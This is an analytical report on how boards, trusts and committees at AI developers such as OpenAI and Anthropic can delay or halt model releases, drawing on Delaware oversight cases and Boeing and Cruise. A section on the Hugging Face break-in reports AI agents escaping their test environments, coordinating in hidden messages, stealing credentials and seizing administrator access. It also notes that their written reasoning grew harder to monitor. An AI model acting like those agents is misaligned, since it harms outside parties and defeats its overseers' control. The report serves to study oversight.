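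In 2015, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against GM's directors over faulty ignition switches linked to more than 100 deaths. GM had a system for reporting risks to its board, and even a poor system counts as an attempt at oversight. The plaintiffs' real complaint was that GM should have had a better one.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the plaintiff got past this stage. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria bacteria. Three people died, and the company had to recall all its products. Managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board's minutes contained no sign that directors heard about them. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

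Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and that managers had discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough, and that following regulations did not show that the board was monitoring food safety. Because the company made only ice cream, food safety was "mission critical", and the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

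Boeing's shareholders used the same argument. They first used their right to inspect the company's records and received more than 600,000 pages. In September 2021, in *In re Boeing*, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed their claim against the directors to proceed on both grounds. Before the crashes, no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not regularly discuss it, and managers mentioned it only when they chose to. The Lion Air crash was then a warning the directors could not have missed. According to the records, they first held a call about it more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they decided to delay their own investigation.

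Zurn also treated Calhoun's interviews as evidence against the board. If directors described oversight that had not happened, a judge could infer that they knew they should have provided it.

A judge at that stage has to assume that the plaintiffs' properly supported allegations are true, so her ruling did not find the directors liable. The directors settled before trial, in November 2021, for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and to appoint an ombudsperson for employees' concerns.

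Such records have been harder for shareholders to get since March 2025, when Delaware limited most inspections to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. That limit might have mattered less in these two cases than it sounds, because the strongest evidence against Blue Bell's directors was what their minutes left out.

The duty is easier to satisfy than either case suggests. A board that receives safety reports every month, discusses them and approves a dangerous launch anyway has probably done what the law requires, unless it knowingly ignores a warning or allows the company to break the law. Directors who want to avoid being sued therefore have reason to set up a committee and keep good minutes, neither of which delays a launch.

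### Do owners act only after harm?

| Company | Legal power | Information | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Google, the sole shareholder | Founders knew the research best; Google knew its cost | Founders' request for independence; no accident | Google ended the talks in 2021 and later merged DeepMind with Google Brain |
| Cruise | GM, with about 79 per cent; state agencies controlled permits | More than 100 staff knew of the dragging by the next morning; the DMV said it was not told | DMV suspension, three weeks after the crash | Chief executive resigned; GM closed the taxi business a year later |
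| Boeing | Board of directors; the FAA could ground aircraft | Managers had no duty to report on safety to the board | Second crash and the grounding | Board dismissed the chief executive after nine months; insurers paid a settlement |

The table partly supports the idea that owners step in only after harm has occurred, but harm alone prompted little action. Boeing's board kept Muilenburg in his job after the first crash. At Cruise, the joint investigation began the day after the company lost its permit, rather than right after the woman was injured. In both cases, the people in charge acted when a regulator had stopped the product and the company was losing money.

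Owners can also act early when the dispute is about business. In December 2021 GM removed Cruise's previous chief executive, Dan Ammann, though no accident had prompted the decision. Bloomberg reported that he and Barra had disagreed about strategy and about when to take Cruise public. Google acted just as deliberately when it refused DeepMind's proposals. Both companies could evidently overrule a subsidiary's leaders, which makes it harder to excuse GM's late response to safety worries as respect for Cruise's independence.

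These three cases cannot show how often owners wait too long, because they are well known only because something went badly wrong or insiders talked. If a board quietly delayed an aircraft for six months and avoided an accident, there would be no crash to investigate and probably no lawsuit in which its minutes became public.

### Where the comparison with AI laboratories fails

DeepMind is an AI laboratory, so its history applies fairly directly to others. Boeing and Cruise are less reliable guides, mainly because regulators decided so much of the outcome. The DMV stopped Cruise's driverless taxis in California with one order, and the FAA grounded the MAX across the United States. No American agency issues permits like these for chatbots. An AI company's board might therefore never face the kind of order that finally made GM and Boeing act.

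Harm from an AI model is also harder to see. Boeing's directors knew within hours that an aircraft had crashed, and investigators could establish where the Cruise taxi was at each fraction of a second and why it moved. If a model helps someone plan a crime, the company may not find out, and people can argue about whether the criminal would have managed without it. After its taxi's crash, Cruise could recall the software in all 950 of its cars, but a company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them.

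Staff had less power at Cruise than at OpenAI. Vogt, like Altman, was a co-founder with great influence over his company, but nobody offered to hire all of his employees. GM also had legal authority over Cruise and funded it, as Google did with DeepMind, and an owner with both can enforce its decisions. At OpenAI, legal authority and funding were separate.

The duty to monitor carries over to AI developers only in part. Shareholders bring these cases to recover the company's losses, and Blue Bell and Boeing lost a great deal. If a model harmed strangers while sales kept growing, shareholders would have little reason to sue because there would be little to recover. Delaware judges are also most willing to blame directors when a company has broken the law, and AI developers are subject to far fewer safety rules than aircraft makers.

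In one respect, though, a specialised AI company is in a weaker position than Boeing was. A company that sells little except AI models, and publicly says they could be catastrophically dangerous, would struggle to argue that their safety was not mission critical. Alphabet's directors, who also oversee a search engine, an advertising business and driverless taxis, could more easily argue that they could not monitor everything.

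## Can OpenAI's board now stop a release?

A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board has the formal power to halt the release of any model, even one that passes the company's own safety tests. The committee's chair has testified that it formally requested delays twice. But OpenAI has not named the models, and the chair recalled no resistance, so there is no publicly known case of the committee having to overcome opposition. Its clearest power is over releases, but the agents that broke into another company in July 2026 did so during internal testing.

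### The board after Altman's return

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when OpenAI announced the result of the WilmerHale review. Three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who later left the board to run OpenAI's applications business.

That May the board created a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as a member, so he helped supervise his own staff's safety work. He left the committee in September, when OpenAI turned it into a "Board oversight committee" with authority to delay launches, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. The Decoder listed four members at that point. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The others were Seligman, the retired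 US Army general Paul Nakasone, and Adam D'Angelo, the only remaining director who had voted to dismiss Altman.

OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped the plan in 2025 after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The two officials could intervene because they supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity".

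In October 2025 the for-profit arm instead became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls. Fortune (2025) reported the terms the day they came out. The nonprofit held only about 26 per cent of the shares at that point, but a special class of stock gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. It keeps that control only while it holds the special stock, and its own board decides whether to give it up.

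### What the committee can do

The conditions that both states attached to the conversion are the best public evidence of the committee's powers. The fullest text is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. It gives the committee three main powers:

- to oversee and review the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models
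- to require measures that reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release
- to approve or reject the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the nonprofit and the company

The second power matters most for a launch. Suppose a model scores just below the level at which OpenAI's frontier safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, require extra safeguards. The executives could correctly say that the model had passed, but the committee could still stop its release.

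Directors must also decide safety and security questions by considering only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so they could not count lost revenue as a reason to launch on time. On other business, they balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit.

The rule is strict, but a director who wants to launch could get around it by arguing that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, which would be bad for humanity as well as for OpenAI's income. That argument is sometimes sincere, and an outsider would struggle to tell when it was not.

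It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the conversion, pointed out in November 2025 that the attorneys general define safety and security issues to include everything the committee's members decide in that role. A decision therefore clearly counts once it reaches the committee, but it may never get there if executives treat it as routine engineering. The contract might settle this, but OpenAI has not published it, and the memorandum says only that the approval right should be "consistent with current practice".

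Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, thought the deal gave the committee a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Both could be right, since Bartlett was describing the terms of the deal and Weissman was describing how the nonprofit had acted in practice.

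### What the committee sees

Senior managers brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. Kolter does not sit on the company's board, but he may attend all meetings of the board and its committees. He also receives everything the directors regularly get, and any extra material they receive about safety and security.

That is a large improvement on 2022, when OpenAI did not tell its directors about ChatGPT in advance. But Kolter's rights mostly let him see what the company's directors see, so if executives tell them nothing about a problem, he has no document about it to request.

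The committee also has little help of its own. Not For Private Gain (2026) audited OpenAI's compliance in September 2026 and found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time directors. According to Field in The Verge's running notes on the trial, Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. However, they work for the company whose decisions he reviews.

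Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so his testimony is weak evidence for the coalition's view that OpenAI's leaders had forgotten the nonprofit's oversight role. Still, a grant-making organisation with no safety staff will find it hard to challenge a technical report from people who have spent months with the model.

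The coalition audited each condition, and its findings on those that bear most directly on the board's independence are in the table.

| Condition | Position in early September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, by late October 2026 | None named; the two directors who joined in July sit on both boards |
| A contract giving the committee its approval right | Not published |
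| Staff and resources for the nonprofit, at the company's expense | No oversight staff announced; no chief executive |
| A majority of independent directors on the company's board | Altman is the only employee, but most directors have business ties to OpenAI or its market |
| Audit, pay and nomination committees made up of independent directors | No public confirmation that they exist |
| A yearly public report on the mission | First report not yet published |

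The lawyers and campaigners who wrote the audit wanted stricter terms, and much of their criticism concerns things OpenAI has not disclosed. A contract that is kept secret may still have good terms. But they also marked OpenAI as compliant on the power to halt releases, so the audit is hard to dismiss as a list of complaints.

### If the executives refused

If the committee halts a launch, the memorandum gives executives no right to overrule it. They could appeal to the nonprofit's full board, which gave the committee its powers in September 2024 and could presumably take them back.

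OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's powers, but it does not need his consent. The memorandum sets no minimum notice period for such a change, although it requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control. It also does not mention replacing the committee's ordinary members, which could change a decision even if the committee's powers stayed the same.

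The full board has ten members: the four on the 2024 committee, Altman, Taylor, Desmond-Hellmann, the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi, and two bank chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince. All except Kolter also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counts six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, the companies that Vélez, Vince and D'Angelo run are OpenAI customers, and Altman has invested in some of its suppliers. Buying software from OpenAI is a much weaker conflict than owning a large stake in it, but the four directors without listed ties could not win a vote alone.

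The committee looks more independent than the board. If its membership has not changed since 2024, D'Angelo is the only one of its four members with a listed tie, and he has voted against Altman before.

A dispute over one launch would also differ from the one in November 2023, because a delay of a few weeks threatens neither the company's survival nor the value of employees' shares. Some employees would probably welcome a delay. According to three former OpenAI researchers, 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The board could face more pressure close to a stock market listing, which OpenAI's finance chief has told staff to expect in 2027 or sooner. A halt that put the listing at risk would give employees a financial reason to resist, as the threat to a share sale did in 2023.

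### Two delays on the record

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions, its questions or requests for more data before a final review had ended up delaying a model. He added that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is the only public record of the committee using its power. It is fairly good evidence because he was under oath and knew the facts first-hand. But he also had a reason to make the committee sound effective, since OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its mission. His testimony weakens Weissman's claim that the nonprofit never imposes its values, although without dates it is unclear whether the delays came before or after Weissman made that claim.

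Kolter did not say in his testimony which models were delayed, for how long, or why. A delay could mean a two-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month wait for a new safeguard. He also described the committee as requesting delays, though the documents give it the power to insist on them. The company may have agreed because it knew the committee could insist, or because it wanted more time anyway.

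There is no public record of the committee ordering a halt against the executives' wishes, but this is weak evidence about how strong the committee is. A powerful committee might rarely need to refuse a release, because executives who expect a refusal may fix a model before they submit it. A committee reluctant to refuse would leave the same record. The informal delays slightly support the first explanation, because they suggest that the members ask questions the staff can't always answer at once.

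OpenAI could make this much clearer if, some months after releasing a model, it published the date, length and general reason for each delay. By then, the details would reveal few commercial secrets.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing repeatedly escaped from the sealed computer environments meant to contain them. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain assembled a timeline from OpenAI's own reports, an outside investigation and news articles:

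| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents working on separate tasks begin to exchange messages on an improvised board |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server; OpenAI repairs it and unintentionally wipes the message board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the cybersecurity evaluations |
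| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack on its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use it on these evaluations.

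The committee's power to halt a release would not have prevented any of this, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. The important decisions were whether to stop the evaluation on 27 June and whether to restart it on 7 July, and employees made both within days.

The committee's other powers might have applied. It oversees model development as well as deployment, and a decision to keep testing agents that have escaped is almost certainly a safety decision. The memorandum could be read broadly, as letting the committee suspend an evaluation to reduce risk, or more narrowly, as allowing nothing stronger than halting a release, since the text lists no stronger measure.

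In practice the answer depends on what the committee knew. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the members about the earlier escapes. If nobody had, the reporting system failed much as Boeing's did before its crashes. If the members knew and let the evaluations continue, they misjudged the danger, which would be worse for them in court because it would suggest they had ignored a warning.

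Staff may also not have known what to report, since some had noticed the message board in May without understanding what it meant. A committee of part-time directors would have done no better with the same facts. A standing rule would help more than better judgement, because nobody would have to recognise the danger before reporting it. For example, staff could be required to tell the committee within a day whenever a model gets out of its test environment.

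### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court could decide that claim without examining the committee, since the question would be how the company tested its agents. But the state can usually demand internal documents in a lawsuit, and those could show what information reached the directors and when.

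The state could also use the memorandum, in which its attorney general relied on what OpenAI had told him, agreed not to oppose the conversion, and reserved his rights. Disputes about the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. If executives had kept the committee from learning about the earlier escapes, he could argue that OpenAI had not given the committee the oversight role it was promised. The memorandum lists no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide what OpenAI should do to remedy one.

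A third route is California's AI safety law, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks its own published framework. OpenAI wrote a separate framework for this law in May 2026. Not For Private Gain says the framework mostly covers models released to outside users. If so, it might not apply to a break-in during internal testing. The fines would also be small for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March. An order requiring better reporting to the directors would probably change more than a fine would.

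### Who slowed down Astra?

OpenAI delayed its next major model, Astra, twice after the break-in. In August it announced that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It slowed development until it had suitable safeguards, as the framework required, and told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

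Later that month OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in training. Fortune (2026) reported that the new security controls would increase the computing needed for parts of training by about 20 per cent, and that OpenAI had "incurred great cost". OpenAI denied that the controls were a direct reaction to the break-in. It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

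The rewrite was overdue because the existing framework did not set out safeguards for models at the critical level. OpenAI had left them out, planning to add them before any model reached that level. The committee can be stricter than the company's thresholds, but without a finished standard for the critical level, its members would have had to rely on their own judgement or on safeguards that staff were still designing.

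In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to worries raised by the company's researchers. The word "scraps" in Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) made the decision sound more final than "delays" or "holds off".

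Neither explanation mentions an order from the committee, so these delays should not be added to the two that Kolter described in May, before any of this happened. Committee members may well have asked questions that influenced both decisions, but the public evidence suggests that executives and staff slowed Astra down themselves. That is better than a fight with the board, but it doesn't show whether the board would prevail in one.

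### Staff pressure on Greg Brockman

In 2026, OpenAI's employees won a dispute with the company's president, Greg Brockman, over political donations rather than a release. Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections) that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. The group had announced that the couple would give another $25 million.

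Some employees saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Brockman said he had given the money in a personal capacity. *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, an article in Transformer, cites an employee who said that staff pressed Chris Lehane, the global affairs chief, at a tense meeting in May to clarify the company's links with the group. On 1 June OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the group. Transformer objected that one of the group's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". The article's headline borrowed the words the board had used against Altman in 2023.

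*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that about ten days after the post, Brockman told staff he had no plans to give more and felt "terrible" about the distraction. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. The alliance later credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for his change of mind. It had an interest in saying so, but Brockman's message also supports that account.

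*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article based on internal messages, presented the episode as a contest the staff had won. Brockman is no longer a director, and the reports do not describe any role for the board. Employees evidently still have some of the power they used to support a founder in 2023, and they can also use it against one.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

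The dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni was more closely connected to the board. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed the three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies. They wrote that they had followed "the working norms of the time" and denied being the source of a leak to The Information. They argued that if employees can be dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, no employee can know what is allowed. They thought former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

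OpenAI answered the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company also denied firing the researchers for raising safety concerns.

Both sides could be partly right. Managers can ignore a strict written policy for years, so an employee who follows the usual practice breaks the policy. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, who had approved it, and whether colleagues had done the same without punishment. Without those facts, OpenAI's investigation is as hard to assess as the WilmerHale review.

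The researchers' work makes the case more important than an ordinary personnel dispute. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the break-in, Korbak as the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator. Korbak had also studied why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, linked the whole dismissed group to the investigation in the headline, but the letter mentions such work only for Korbak and Balesni. None of this is evidence that OpenAI dismissed the researchers because of what they had found.

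Public accounts attribute the dismissals to the company, not the directors. The committee became involved because the researchers appealed to it. Even if it has no say over who works at OpenAI, it has good reason to investigate, because its members rely on safety staff for nearly everything they know about a model and would be the last to find out if those staff stopped volunteering bad news. They could review the evidence privately, without exposing confidential information, and tell employees what the rules are.

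### "Whistleblower" and "breach of trust"

News outlets differed in how they reported OpenAI's claim that the three researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust". CBS News put the phrase in quotation marks in its headline and added "alleged". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also used quotation marks in its summary, but without "alleged", so a hurried reader might take the breach as established. However, its headline tied the firings to a dispute over AI risks, a link OpenAI denied.

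Other outlets led with the researchers' side. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) put the researchers' warning of a "chilling" effect in the summary, and Forlini's headline used "abrupt", echoing the letter's complaint about how OpenAI carried out the dismissals. All of these words came from one of the parties, and the outlets at least put them in quotation marks so readers could tell.

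None of these headlines called the three "whistleblowers", a sympathetic word that would not have fitted their own account. A whistleblower discloses wrongdoing, usually against an employer's wishes. The three denied the leak and maintained that they had worked as colleagues normally did. Calling them whistleblowers would have implied that they had passed on something they were supposed to keep secret, as OpenAI alleged, but that doing so was excusable.

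## Can Anthropic's board and trust restrain its executives?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace most of the company's directors, and those directors can hold back a model or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust could therefore stop a release, but only indirectly and probably slowly. When Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, Amodei seems to have made the decision, not the board or the trust.

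### Who elects the directors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to list its shares, which began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing with American securities regulators, describes how shareholders' power is divided between the trust and the company's seven co-founders.

The trust holds the only Class T share. With it, the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors, but they have no vote on ordinary shareholder business and no claim on profits. The co-founders own Founder LLC, which holds the only Class F share. That share always carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors.

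The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their share of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5 per cent of the company, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of it. Unless most of them agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among public shareholders, so a deadlock among the founders would let outside investors decide.

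The Class F share lapses after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report republished by KSL. The trust's share has no expiry date.

The board looked like this in October 2026, according to KSL and to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post:

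| Director | Who filled the seat | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Ordinary shareholders | Chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Ordinary shareholders | President; chairs the board |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investors with preferred shares | |
| Reed Hastings | Trust | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Trust | Safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan | Trust | Safety and risk committee |
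| Vacant since May | Trust | |

The vacancy left the trust's appointees with three of the board's six votes. Under the company's charter at the time, Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Until the trustees filled the seat, he, his sister and one investor could have overruled the trust's appointees, even though the trust nominally controlled the board.

Both known members of the safety and risk committee are trust appointees, which gives the trust some influence where it matters most. But Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from some of its board independence rules, and Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and governance committee.

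### Why Anthropic built it this way

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. In its explanation of the trust, Anthropic argues that this permission is not enough, because the law makes directors accountable only to shareholders. Trustees with no financial stake were supposed to provide the missing accountability. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan for the trust to elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

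The founders' 50.1 per cent came later and serves a different purpose. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people who said the extra votes would help protect the founders from outside shareholders. The filing, as KSL quotes it, calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

This is a reasonable safeguard if Amodei holds back a profitable model, because angry investors cannot vote him off the board. But the same votes protect him if he releases a model too early and investors would have preferred to wait, perhaps because they fear lawsuits. The founders' share makes it easier for them to do what they think is right, whether that means releasing a model or holding it back.

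The trust is left to restrain the founders, and critics doubt that it is suited to the job. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that choosing five people for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thought might preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. Anthropic says the existing trustees now choose new ones, but in consultation with the company.

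The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a more specific complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writing that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The membership supports this. In October the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. The filing says the trust should have expertise in AI safety, but none of the four made a career in it.

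Trustees do not have to run safety tests themselves, and people used to running large institutions may be better at choosing directors than a machine-learning researcher. But they would have more trouble deciding whether to believe a test report. If Amodei told them a worrying result was an artefact of the test, they would need someone outside his chain of command to tell them whether he was right.

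### If the trust wanted to delay a release

Suppose Anthropic has finished testing a new model. The trustees find the results worrying and want a three-month delay, while Amodei wants to launch in two weeks.

The trustees can act only if they know about the results. According to loops, the charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. An ordinary launch may not count as a transfer, since users reach the model through Anthropic's own servers. The 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy gave the trustees more information. It left decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", but required them to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the trust before going ahead.

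Anthropic's trustees can advise Amodei to delay a release, but he can refuse. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the company's IPO filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

**Persuading the directors.** The trustees would next turn to the directors they appointed. They cannot order those directors to vote for a delay, because directors must use their own judgement. If the other three directors all side with Amodei, the result depends on the fourth trust seat:

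| The trust's directors | For delay | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, all in favour | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| Four, one against | 3 | 4 | Launch |
| Three, all in favour, one seat empty | 3 | 3 | Launch, if the chief executive still breaks ties |

The trust therefore needs all four of its appointees to vote together, or the support of at least one of the other three directors. That margin is thin for a technical question on which sensible people could disagree.

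If a trust-appointed director votes to launch the model, the trustees can remove that director and elect another. They would have to find a qualified person willing to join a board in the middle of a dispute, and the model could be on sale before they did. Anthropic could withdraw it later, but by then customers would have built products on it.

The founders could also dispute the appointment, and the dispute can end in an employee vote. Staff other than the co-founders hold Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters and no claim on profits. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an employee who leaves for a rival loses these shares. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' votes as tie-breakers. Mowshowitz reads the final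 terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

Employees might side with either the trustees or the executives. Many joined Anthropic because of its reputation for caution, and they might back the trustees if they had seen the test results. But they also own shares that a delay could make less valuable, and they work for the founders every day. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023 even though several knew of the complaints against him. Giving employees a formal vote at least makes them part of the procedure, so neither side has to guess how many would resign.

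If the board voted to delay a release, Amodei would have to obey or risk dismissal. Dismissing him would not end the founders' majority, because the Class F share lasts until only two founders are left. The founders could not use that majority to remove the trust's four directors, but they could use it to keep allies in the other three seats.

The board would still be in a stronger position than OpenAI's directors were in 2023, when they had no outside body to support them. If the directors resigned under pressure, the trust could choose their successors, and the founders would not automatically regain control.

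Financial pressure might settle the matter before any of these votes. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic might miss if it delayed a release for long. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power and had $131 billion in hand. Anthropic could easily afford to delay one model by three months, but a director asked to approve a year's delay would have to consider whether the company could still pay for its chips.

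### What is still secret

Until late October the public could not read the rules that govern the trust. On 7 October, loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor a separate "Voting Agreement" was available, and suspected that the Voting Agreement might bind the trust to appoint certain directors. Rijo's list of the filing's 33 exhibits includes "the trust and founder agreements", so the trust agreement now seems to be public. The list has no document called a voting agreement, but it includes a stockholders' agreement that might have replaced it.

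Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. Without those figures, outsiders cannot work out how much a delayed release would cost, or how long a delay could last before it put the funding at risk.

The largest gap is in the rules for release decisions. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board over a dangerous model. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, a named committee can halt a release. Anthropic's directors have the same power under general corporate law, but nothing requires them to review each release.

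The public also does not know how often the trustees have objected to anything. The contents page of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists a closing commentary from the trust. Future editions would be a good place for the trustees to report how many times they asked for a delay and what happened next.

### How the scaling policy changed

Directors can more easily delay a model if the company has already promised to wait. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training or release of more powerful models if adequate safeguards were not ready. It made this commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework.

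The policy led Anthropic to launch Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, because the company could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The launch complied with the policy, but days earlier Anthropic had narrowed the security standard the model had to meet, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic dropped the central promise in February 2026. Time magazine reported that the new policy no longer committed the company to stop if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic would consider a delay if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, argued that promises by a single company made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

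Kaplan's argument has some force, but the new policy requires a cautious director to prove more. Under the old policy, a director could point to an unfinished safeguard and say that the company had agreed to wait. Now the director also has to win an argument about Anthropic's place in the race, and the executives have most of the information about that.

### METR's findings and the November threshold

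The policy also has a threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI research. The threshold matters because a company whose models help build their successors might gain dangerous capabilities faster than it can test for them. Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects that much acceleration.

The evaluator METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

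Five days later, Anthropic said in an amendment to its securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed in current models. METR's estimate and Anthropic's statement can both be true, since faster progress on well-specified tasks may not be the kind of acceleration the threshold measures. Still, Anthropic's wording plays down the evidence METR had just published.

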